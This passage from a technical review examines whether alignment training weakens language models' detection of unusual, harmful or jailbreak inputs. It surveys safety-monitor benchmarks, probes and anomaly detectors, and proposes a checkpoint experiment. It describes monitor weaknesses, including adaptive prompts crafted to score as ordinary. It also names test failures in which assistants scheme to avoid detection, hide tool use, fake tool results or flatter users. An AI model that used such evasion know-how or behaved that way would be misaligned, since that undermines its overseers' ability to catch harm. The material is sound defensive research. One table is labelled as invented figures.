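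These remedies also don't make an aligned model's perplexity on user text track rarity again. A developer who still has the base model can use it to score how unusual each input is, and use the aligned model to write the reply. Someone who has only the aligned model can reset the threshold to correct for a uniform rise in perplexity, but that won't correct for a rise that varies by type of text.

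## Whether aligned models detect harmful and adversarial inputs less well

Developers also care whether alignment weakens the novelty signal because they would like to use it to catch dangerous requests. If such requests look different from normal ones, a detector could stop even new kinds before the model answers.

This plan treats three different properties as one. An input is unusual if it differs from the reference set. It is harmful if a good answer would help someone do damage. It is adversarial if someone designed it to make a system fail. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that tries to get past an assistant's refusals. The reference set in the table is ordinary English conversations with an assistant.

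| Input | Unusual | Harmful | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flight booking in Swahili | Yes | No | No |
| "How can I board with a friend's passport?" | No | Yes | No |
| The same question inside a long role-play with invented rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same question, reworded in plain English to avoid a refusal | No | Yes | Yes |

A perfect detector of unusual inputs would flag the harmless booking and miss two of the three harmful requests.

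### Distance from helpful conversations

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) ran an early test of the idea on large language models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used two sets of conversations. Crowdworkers asked for help with everyday tasks in one set and tried to provoke harmful responses in the other. The researchers fitted a detector to the helpful conversations alone and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay from those of the helpful conversations.

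The experiment used models of up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models did better, and the middle layers of the large models worked best. The highest AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of the 64-layer, 52-billion-parameter model. It is unclear from the account of the experiment whether this model was a base model or had already gone through RLHF, so the result cannot show what alignment did to the signal.

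The score was a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. If $\delta$ is a prompt's deviation from the mean of the helpful data and $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps only the variances on the diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the score is

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta - \delta^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}\delta,$$

with higher values for more unusual prompts. The second term removes the part of the distance that comes from each number being unusual on its own, which leaves unusual combinations. Suppose two features, for how technical and how formal a text is, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A text one unit above average on both scores $1.05 - 2 = -0.95$. A text one unit above average on one and one unit below on the other scores $20 - 2 = 18$, because technical texts are rarely informal. The variant beat the standard distance at every layer and model size, but it has an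 odd side effect. A text three units above average on both features scores −8.5, which makes it look more ordinary than the average text.

Bai and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the frozen activations, using the helpful data and just 10 harmful prompts. This raised the AUROC of the largest model to 0.94. A model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the largest model without harmful examples. The activations evidently held more information about harmful requests than their distance from helpful ones captured. Some of that information may not have been about harm, since the crowdworkers followed different instructions for the two sets, which probably also differed in topic and tone.

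### The MOOD benchmark

Testing a safety monitor on new kinds of failure is difficult because published monitors were already trained on most known kinds. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) solved this by training their own monitors on data that left out some failures. Monitors in their benchmark, MOOD, can be built only from a pretrained model and a restricted training set. That set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, with prompts from Anthropic's public data, and 533,620 general instruction-following examples.

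Seven test sets contain the failures left out of training. In four of them the prompts are unusual:

- jailbreaks
- conversations in which the assistant pretends that a missing or failed software tool worked
- conversations in which it hides that it used a tool
- requests for code that the assistant answers with insecure code

The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses, in which the assistant schemes to avoid detection, flatters the user to an extreme degree or tries to control them. These test whether a monitor detects strange behaviour by the assistant rather than strange inputs.

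The main monitor is a guard model, a pretrained language model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They then added a detector's score to the guard model's:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

Here a high score means that a conversation is unsafe or unusual. The weight $\lambda$ is the largest that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations flagged, and the threshold is set so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe ones. The table gives recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

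| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
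| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the first row, which is not a new kind of failure. The averages over only the seven new kinds are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%, which are lower but show a similar improvement.

The added detectors improved detection most for jailbreaks, the clearest adversarial inputs in the benchmark. They helped very little with conversations about tools and code, although these look quite unlike the training data. Perplexity works badly on these conversations because it is averaged over the whole conversation. In one example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, but so few of the tokens are surprising that they barely raise the average.

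Adding the detectors can be worth more than a larger model. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model from the same family with 32 billion parameters and no detector. But the size of the gain depends on the threshold. For Gemma 2 9B, the Mahalanobis detector added 12.2 percentage points when the monitor could flag 2% of safe conversations, and only 1.2 points when it could flag 0.5%. (The appendix with these figures gives 43.1% at the 1% threshold, not 44.8%, so small differences deserve little weight.)

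Feng and colleagues also asked an instruction-tuned model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Adding its answers to the guard model's score gave an average of 41.2%, lower than the Mahalanobis detector achieved. This fits the view that a model's hidden states contain more information than its answers, though an untrained habit of giving round numbers would also make the answers imprecise.

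### Whose activations the detector uses

The comparison in MOOD that bears most directly on fine-tuning is in an appendix. Feng and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis detector to either the pretrained Gemma 2 9B or the guard model they had made from it, and tried three ways of combining the hidden states of a conversation's tokens. They always added the detector to the same guard model, which had an average recall of 38.8% on its own.

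| Hidden states used | From the pretrained model | From the guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Largest value of each number | 40.0% | 40.6% |
| Last token only | 39.4% | 44.8% |

Safety training made the last token's hidden state much more useful to the detector, but left the average of the hidden states over all tokens no better or worse. For jailbreaks, the last-token detector raised recall from 46.3% to 50.0% with the pretrained model and to 64.7% with the guard model.

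Feng and colleagues give two reasons. First, the classifier uses only the last token's hidden state, so training shapes that state more than any other. Second, only the last token's hidden state can include information from the whole conversation. Only the first reason can explain the difference between the columns, because the second applies equally to the pretrained model. The first is also consistent with the view that fine-tuning sharpens the signal for distinctions it trains on.

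The comparison is a limited test of novelty detection. Recall counts only unsafe conversations, and a new kind of unsafe conversation may lie far from the safe ones because it resembles familiar unsafe ones. The guard model's hidden states would then provide a second measure of harm. The rule for choosing the weight $\lambda$ also gives little influence to a detector whose scores vary a lot among familiar conversations, so a small gain does not prove that the detector separates unusual inputs badly. Feng and colleagues do not report AUROCs for the two detectors on their own.

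The guard model learned to output one judgement, as the RoBERTa classifiers did, and never went through preference training, so it isn't an aligned assistant either. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also measures Mahalanobis distances in a guard model's own features, but averages over tokens in the second-to-last layer. Averaging removed the guard model's advantage in MOOD, although AdaptiveGuard also differs from MOOD in using separate means for safe and unsafe inputs.

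### Harmless Swahili and collapsed distinctions

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 familiar safe conversations into Swahili to see how the monitors treat unusual but harmless inputs. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with the perplexity detector and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector.

The detector failed as a safety monitor, but the result is useful evidence about the novelty signal. The Mahalanobis detector used the guard model's hidden states, and translating a conversation changes its language without making it any less safe, so translation is a nearly pure background shift. The difference between English and Swahili in the guard model was still large enough to set off nearly every alarm. Training a classifier therefore does not always erase information that its labels do not need. The pretrained model might have separated the languages even more clearly,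 but the study does not report that model's false alarms.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left recall at 44.8%. A short calculation shows how so few examples can do so much. Suppose the reference set has $N$ conversations, and $m$ new ones all lie in roughly the same place, at a squared distance $q$ from the mean. Adding them increases the variance in that direction, and the squared distance becomes approximately

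$$\frac{q}{1 + \frac{m}{N}q}.$$

With $N = 20{,}000$, $m = 20$ and $q = 10{,}000$, it drops to about 909. The distance shrinks more when the new texts lie further out. Feng and colleagues see this as an easy way for developers to remove false alarms after checking that the inputs are harmless. However, a harmful request in Swahili would also score as less unusual, and the system would depend on the guard model to detect the harm.

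Feng and colleagues nevertheless suspect that fine-tuning discards some distinctions, and suggest that hidden states "can collapse distinctions that are not relevant within the model's training set". When they plotted the guard model's hidden states along the directions of greatest variation, familiar conversations lay mainly along one line from safe to unsafe, and so did several of the new failures.

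This summarizes the erasure view, but the plot is weak evidence for it. The plot covers only the directions with the most variation, and unusual inputs often stand out in other directions. The paper also has no matching plot for the pretrained model, so the overlap may have existed before fine-tuning.

### Jailbreaks as unusual inputs

Some recent work treats prompt filtering entirely as OOD detection. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that jailbreaks must depart from natural language to work, so a system can learn what safe prompts look like and flag everything else. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It converts each prompt into vectors with three text encoders, then compares the positions of those vectors with the positions of the safe prompts' vectors.

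T3 performed very well on AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, where its two versions had AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.968. On HarmBench, another such collection, they scored 0.810 and 0.758. They scored only 0.580 and 0.679 on XSTest, which contains short questions that are easy to misjudge from their wording. Those questions closely resemble ordinary user input, so a detector of unusual text has little to distinguish them by.

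An older method, which fits Gaussian distributions to the safe prompts, did worse than guessing on AdvBench, with an AUROC of 0.274. It usually rated harmful requests as more ordinary than safe ones. One possible reason is that AdvBench requests closely resemble one another, while safe prompts cover many subjects. Ironic tweets caused the same problem in Saghir's experiment. T3 used three encoders, including the one used by the older method, so the older method probably had access to at least some of the same information.

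T3 reads separate encoders, so its results are not evidence about the chat model it protects. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead read the hidden states of aligned models, including the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They found that detectors relying on a fixed distance or boundary wrongly flag harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history, and that attackers who know how a detector works can write prompts that it scores as ordinary. Against such attacks, the share of jailbreaks caught by one earlier detector fell almost to zero.

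Their own detector tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts, while jailbreaks often start near openly harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. A detector that read only a late layer could therefore miss a difference that is clear in an earlier one. On Llama 2, their detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words.

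These results show that an attack need not look strange. Attacks written in fluent, ordinary language may not be unusual as text, and attackers have good reason to write them this way. If a model failed to flag such an attack as unusual, that would not mean it had lost any novelty signal.

### Base and aligned models compared

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of alignment on jailbreak detection. Kadali and Papalexakis compared base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They also tested an "abliterated" Llama, an instruction-tuned model modified to remove its tendency to refuse. For each layer, they compressed the hidden states of harmless and jailbreak prompts into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

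The classifiers did well in every model, and the groups became separable in the early layers. The base models had never learned to refuse, so this separation cannot depend on refusal training. The groups also remained separable after instruction tuning and after the removal of refusals.

Still, this is a rather easy test. The jailbreaks were mostly role-plays and explicit instructions to ignore safety rules, which differ obviously from normal prompts, and the study does not describe matching the prompts for length. When classifiers do well on every model, a moderate loss of signal can go unnoticed. The classifiers were also trained on labelled jailbreaks, so they could have kept working after alignment even if a detector based on distance from harmless prompts had become less accurate.

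Researchers disagree about how deeply alignment changes the way models process harmful requests. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) concludes that models distinguish malicious from normal inputs in their early layers, using concepts learned in pretraining, and that alignment connects this distinction to a refusal in the middle layers. On this account, jailbreaks usually disrupt the connection but not the early distinction. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that alignment also reorganises how a model represents harm. Fully aligned models produced far fewer harmful responses than an instruction-tuned Mistral without explicit safety training, even after the researchers disabled refusals. But that evidence concerns the weights a model needs to write harmful text, and those could change without affecting how well the model recognises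 a harmful request.

### Fine-tuning an aligned model further

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model on their own data, which can make it refuse fewer harmful requests even if the data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or merely stop acting on it. They fitted probes to eight aligned chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data.

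They read the hidden states at two places, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. At each place, they measured in standard deviations the gap between the average probe scores of harmful and harmless requests. They divided this gap by the corresponding gap in the original aligned model, so 1 means no change. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives medians.

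| Probe and position | Refusals mostly kept | Refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, end of request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Harmfulness, end of template | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Length of request, end of template | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the end of the request, the harmfulness probe worked as well as before in every version (AUROC of at least 0.9987), even in a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. In the models with weakened refusals, a probe with its original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

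The AUROC at the end of the template was still at least 0.981 despite so many misses, which can happen when the threshold is no longer in the right place. Suppose harmful requests originally score an average of 10 standard deviations above harmless ones, with the threshold halfway between at 5. If the gap shrinks to 3.8, the average harmful request falls below the threshold, but the AUROC is still about 0.996. Nearly all harmful requests still score higher than nearly all harmless ones, so moving the threshold would repair the detector.

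Measurements at the template's last token alone would suggest that fine-tuning erodes a model's recognition of harm, but measurements at the request's last token give the opposite result for the same models. The length probe is a useful comparison because length is unrelated to harm. It kept a median of 0.99 of its separation at the end of the request but lost a good deal at the end of the template, even where refusals persisted. Some loss at the end of the template therefore seems to be a general effect of training a model on new answers.

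Cao and colleagues started with aligned models and measured how later fine-tuning affected their alignment, so their results don't show how alignment changes a base model. Their requests were also openly harmful. The study is strong evidence that a chat model can comply with a request its hidden states clearly mark as harmful, but it has little bearing on whether those states would mark an unfamiliar jailbreak as unusual.

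### Ordinary text, unusual processing

An input can look normal and still make a model behave abnormally. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch such cases by looking for unusual processing inside the model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on models they had trained to have a hidden quirk. The models learned to answer as well as they could when a question mentioned one set of names, such as Alice, but to use an unreliable shortcut when it mentioned another set, such as Bob. A question might ask whether Bob thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants, which would look ordinary to a reader.

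The detectors trained only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and names that the detectors had not seen, so the trigger was partly hidden among other changes. With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral's score was slightly higher when the careful and careless methods gave the same answer (0.828) than when they gave different ones (0.790), so the hidden states could be used to detect which method the model was using even when both led to the same answer.

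Earlier experiments by the same group, EleutherAI, always used the names Alice and Bob, and detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95. Adding more names made detection harder on some tasks, probably because the early detectors had partly learned to recognise a name.

Results varied by task. Averaged over detectors, the AUROC on addition was 0.864 for Mistral and 0.932 for Llama, but on questions about population it was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama. On sentiment classification, it was close to chance for both. In preliminary tests, Johnston and colleagues found that the modified distance from Anthropic's 2022 work did worse than the ordinary one, so its advantage does not carry over to every problem.

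Johnston and colleagues wonder whether training on more text makes anomalies harder to detect, since Llama is the more capable model, but they cannot tell from only two models. The two models did not differ in alignment training, so the effect of alignment also remains an open question.

### Whether any result shows a loss

No study discussed here shows that alignment training makes a language model worse at detecting adversarial inputs. The closest result is from image classifiers. EleutherAI used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The detector separated altered images from normal ones with an AUROC of around 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in one built to resist such alterations.

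That would make sense if resistance training teaches a network to treat an altered picture much like the original. The network would then handle the alteration better and register it less. Safety training could have a similar effect on a chat model if it taught the model to handle a disguised request exactly like a plain one. But a chat model usually has to refuse harmful requests, so it needs to distinguish them from harmless ones. The image classifier didn't need to make that distinction. The two image classifiers may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers describe the experiment as exploratory.

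The evidence from language models weakly suggests that alignment does not make detection worse. Safety training improved the last-token detector in MOOD, and jailbreaks remained separable in every instruction-tuned model that Kadali and Papalexakis tested. Neither result rules out a loss, because the model in MOOD was a classifier that was never made into an assistant, and every model did well on the jailbreak test.

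## How probes could measure the loss

Researchers could test one novelty detector on every training stage of the same model using only public checkpoints and a few thousand texts. The results would be harder to interpret, because if the detector's AUROC fell between the base model and the aligned one, the hidden states might have lost the information about novelty or might still hold it in a form the detector can't use.

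### Information that a probe can use

Mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract an answer. If an aligned model's hidden states still determine the input text exactly, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text and check whether it was a flight booking or a recipe. By this measure, fine-tuning would have lost no information, even if every practical detector had stopped working.

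Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading. They give the example of intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with an enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Their measure starts from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. If $X$ is the hidden state and $Y$ is the label "ordinary" or "unusual", the usable information is

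$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\bigr].$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label, so $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor can reach. The symbol $\varnothing$ means the predictor doesn't receive the hidden state. With equal numbers of ordinary and unusual texts, the loss without the hidden state is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.2 bits on the base model and 0.5 bits on the aligned model, the usable information drops from 0.8 to 0.5 bits.

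The choice of probe can greatly affect how much usable information is measured. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each either 1 or −1. Ordinary texts have matching signs and unusual texts have opposite signs, with all four combinations equally common. A linear probe can do no better than give every text even odds of being unusual, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. A probe that multiplies the two numbers gets every text right, so the usable information for that probe is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of total information but little that is usable.

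Processing can also increase usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, makes it readable without adding information to it. Fine-tuning could therefore make a distinction easier for a probe to read, even though the hidden states can't contain more information about a text than the text itself does.

Allowing a larger set of probes never reduces the usable information in principle, but it makes that information harder to estimate from limited data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the probes. A very flexible probe may memorise its training texts.

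Results from Barkley and colleagues show how much the choice of detector can matter. In distinguishing film reviews from other texts on the smallest Qwen3 model, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939, while their own detector, ReSCOPED, had 0.764. On the 4-billion-parameter version, the two scored 0.951 and 0.949, respectively. A researcher who used only ReSCOPED on the small model would have greatly underestimated the signal.

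### A test on successive checkpoints

OLMo 3 suits this test because its checkpoints and training data are public. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter assistant, one for the base model and one for each stage of post-training. The 32-billion-parameter version, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used for its injection tests, has a matching set. Ettinger and colleagues also released a 7-billion-parameter variant trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, which could help separate the effects of reinforcement learning and SFT.

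The test would work as follows:

1. Choose a reference set of ordinary texts, more ordinary texts for scoring, and several sets of unusual texts, each with one kind of shift. If the ordinary texts are polite flight requests, one unusual set could use text-message spelling and another could ask for meal vouchers.
2. Give every checkpoint exactly the same tokens and save the hidden states.
3. Refit a Mahalanobis detector at each checkpoint, using that checkpoint's hidden states for the reference set.
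4. Carry the base model's detector forward, applying its mean and covariance unchanged to the later checkpoints.
5. Train a linear probe on labelled ordinary and unusual texts, and both refit it and carry it forward.
6. Ask each checkpoint whether the text is unusual for a flight-booking service, and record the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

Recording probabilities matters because counting replies can miss a signal. In a pilot test by Laubrock, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own German chat messages as AI-written, yet its confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt.

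### How to read the results

The table gives the most likely reading of each pattern.

| Refitted detector | Carried detector | Model's answers | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Hold | The signal survives and the answers reflect it |
| Holds | Fails | Hold or fail | The signal has moved |
| Fails | Fails | Hold or fail | The signal is no longer accessible to this detector |
| Holds | Holds | Fail | The signal survives but the answers don't use it |
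| Fails | Holds | Hold or fail | The refitted detector may have a fitting problem |

A carried Mahalanobis detector can fail even if the signal has hardly moved. Suppose ordinary texts have a variance of 4 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and fine-tuning rotates the whole cloud of hidden states by 30 degrees in that plane. The variance along the second direction becomes

$$4\sin^2 30^\circ + 0.01\cos^2 30^\circ \approx 1.01.$$

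The old detector still divides by 0.01, so this direction adds about 101 to an ordinary text's average squared distance, up from 1. Ordinary texts therefore look extremely unusual, and these large distances may hide any real difference between them and unusual texts.

A linear probe is much less sensitive to rotation, because it uses only one direction. If the direction that separates the two groups rotates by $\theta$ and nothing else changes, the gap between them along the probe's direction is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. At 30 degrees, a gap of 3 standard deviations shrinks to 2.6, and the AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.967.

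Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found this kind of robustness in real models. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a model trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction between safe and unsafe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. A carried linear probe would therefore be useful alongside the carried Mahalanobis detector. If the probe still works but the distance does not, the model probably still represents the distinction in roughly the same place, while its representations of ordinary texts have shifted.

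The type of linear probe may also matter. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that probes based on the difference between two group means transfer best between models, matching or beating logistic regression.

If a model's answers miss unusual inputs that the detectors still catch, comparing them with the base model's answers shows whether alignment caused the failure. Laubrock compared probes with answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts, probes separated the two groups well but the answers did not, and post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity ($d'$) by 0.34 on average. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, several base models answered poorly even though probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, and post-training fixed the answers. Alignment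 can therefore either weaken or strengthen the link between hidden states and answers.

### An example with invented numbers

All the AUROCs in this table are invented.

| Checkpoint | Mahalanobis, refitted | Mahalanobis, carried | Linear probe, refitted | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| SFT | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| DPO | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
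| Final | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The refitted Mahalanobis score falls by 0.04 from the base model to the final one. Suppose each score comes from 500 ordinary and 500 unusual texts. A standard approximation gives standard errors of about 0.0078 for the base score and 0.0101 for the final one. Both scores use the same texts, so their errors tend to move together. If the correlation between the errors is 0.6, the standard error of the difference is

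$$\sqrt{0.0078^2 + 0.0101^2 - 2(0.6)(0.0078)(0.0101)} \approx 0.0083.$$

The 95% confidence interval is $0.04 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0083$, or 0.024 to 0.056, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 texts of each kind, the interval would be about −0.012 to 0.092, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

In a real study, a researcher could use the bootstrap instead of guessing the correlation. The researcher would resample the texts with replacement, compute both AUROCs on the new sample, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the difference between them varies. Texts that come from the same original should be resampled as a group, as in Laubrock's study.

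In this example, the Mahalanobis detector loses a little of the signal, while the linear probe loses almost none. Someone with labelled examples could still easily separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones, and most of the loss is specific to the distance measure. The carried detector fails badly after SFT, so the hidden states have moved. The model's answers are poor at every stage, including the base model, so alignment didn't cause its failure to report unusual inputs.

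The interval accounts only for variation in which texts the researcher scored. A different reference set or another training run could give a different result, so the test is worth repeating on the larger OLMo 3 model and on older model families with public checkpoints.

### Chat template and text length

An aligned model normally receives text inside a chat template, which a base model may rarely have seen. Tsatsos fed every model plain text without a template so that they all processed the same tokens, but plain text is itself unusual for a chat model. A researcher could run the test in both formats, using the same template for the base model. Reading the state at the last token of the user's text avoids the influence of template markers that come after it, but not of those before it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) takes a similar precaution by testing a carried probe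 with a plain prompt and with several system prompts.

Length is easier to control. Laubrock cut every chat message to its first 25 words and discarded shorter ones. If cutting would destroy the texts, usable information offers another way. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a conditional version that removes the contribution of a chosen attribute. For length $L$, it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid L) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid L) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid L, X).$$

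If a probe given only the input's length has a loss of 0.3 bits, and a probe given both the length and the hidden state has a loss of 0.2 bits, the hidden state adds 0.1 bits. Without the length-only probe for comparison, a researcher might credit the hidden state with 0.8 bits.

A classifier that uses only the words of the text is also a useful comparison. Its score is the same at every checkpoint, so it can't explain a change between checkpoints, but it shows how easy the test is. On one set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On another, the advantage was as small as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

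### The reference set

The forum post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights* asks for a test that needs only the model and no dataset. Perplexity comes closest, but a high score can be hard to interpret without an explicit reference set.

The October 2026 benchmark *WildTrace* fine-tuned the OLMo 3 base model on 10,000 conversations and used perplexity to try to identify the training texts. But perplexity also separated mathematics problems from general questions, with an AUROC of 0.949, when neither group was in the training data. The scores reflected the difference in domain, probably because the mathematics was more predictable.

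The same problem inflated the scores when some of the texts really were in the training data. Perplexity separated mathematics problems used in training from unused ones with an AUROC of 0.718. The AUROC rose to 0.968 when the unused texts were general questions instead. With matched texts and models trained at a realistic scale, the best of 13 methods averaged only 0.558.

The researcher may want a novelty test to detect a difference in domain. Swapping the two groups would help show whether the detector compares texts with the chosen reference set or just measures how predictable they are. If general questions became the reference set and mathematics problems the unusual texts, the same perplexity scores would give an AUROC of $1 - 0.949 = 0.051$. A Mahalanobis detector could still score well, because it would be refitted to the new reference set.

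The researcher should also choose the reference set before looking at any results. Because OLMo 3's training data are public, the researcher can draw one reference set from the pretraining corpus and another from the alignment conversations. If detection got worse with the first set but better with the second, alignment would have changed which texts stand out, and reporting a single loss would be misleading.

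### Layers and tokens

The most informative layer may change during training. Tsatsos chose layers without using the prompts he tested on, and for Llama 3.1 8B the choice varied between layers 12 and 23 depending on which prompts he left out. If a researcher tried all 32 layers of OLMo 3 7B and reported the best test score, that score would be partly luck. It is safer to choose the layer using separate texts, or to show the results for every layer.

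Averaging the hidden states of a text's tokens can erase the difference between ordinary and unusual texts. *AP-OOD* illustrates this with texts of two tokens. Ordinary texts have one token near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while unusual texts have one near $(-1,1)$ and one near $(1,-1)$. Both kinds average to about $(0,0)$, so no detector that sees only the averages can tell them apart.

*AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with a weighted one. If the columns of $Z$ are the token vectors, $w$ is a direction learned from ordinary texts and $\beta$ controls how uneven the weights are, the combined vector is

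$$\bar z = Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w).$$

With $w = (1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the two tokens of an ordinary text get weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, and $w^\top \bar z$ is 1.93. The tokens of an unusual text get equal weights, and $w^\top \bar z$ is 0, so the two kinds of text are now easy to tell apart.

The difference also appears in real texts. For a model trained to summarise BBC news, the unusual inputs included articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. On these articles, the Mahalanobis distance on averaged states had an AUROC of 0.690, compared with 0.975 for *AP-OOD*. On everyday chat conversations, which are very different from news, both scored 0.998. Averaging therefore hurts detection most for near OOD, where a loss during alignment might be easiest to miss.

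Training can also change the effect of pooling. In MOOD, safety training improved detection from the last token's state but not from the averaged states. A comparison that used only one of these could miss a change in the other.

### Estimating the covariance

Even when the reference set is large enough to give an invertible covariance matrix, the estimate can be poor. If the 4,096 numbers in an OLMo 3 7B hidden state follow a bell-shaped distribution and the reference set has $N$ texts, the average squared distance of a new ordinary text is too large by a factor of about

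$$\frac{N-1}{N-4{,}098}.$$

The inflation factor is 5.5 with 5,000 reference texts and 1.09 with 50,000. The reference texts themselves don't show this inflation. If a researcher also used them as the ordinary examples in the test, any new text would look unusual, and the AUROC would be far too high. The test therefore needs ordinary texts that are not in the reference set.

The constant $\lambda$ that Barkley and colleagues add to every variance can create an apparent loss, as in the earlier calculation with a shrinking feature. If alignment halved all the hidden states, their variances would fall to a quarter, and the same $\lambda$ would be four times as large relative to them. Setting $\lambda$ as a fixed fraction of the average variance at each checkpoint avoids this.

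These details matter because the directions in which ordinary inputs vary least often contribute most to detection. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.818 using the 96 directions with the least variance, and 0.683 using the 96 with the most.

### The geometry of the hidden states

Mahalanobis scores would not be fully comparable between checkpoints even with a perfect covariance estimate. The distance scales each direction in the hidden states, and training can change how well that scaling suits them without removing the distinction between ordinary and unusual texts.

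*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) found large effects of this kind in image models. The paper compared the standard distance with a relative version, which subtracts the distance from the overall mean of the ordinary images. The relative version helped most in models that had not been fine-tuned on the reference images. In some cases, two of these models then matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts. A researcher who used only the standard distance might have concluded that fine-tuning had added a signal that was already present before it.

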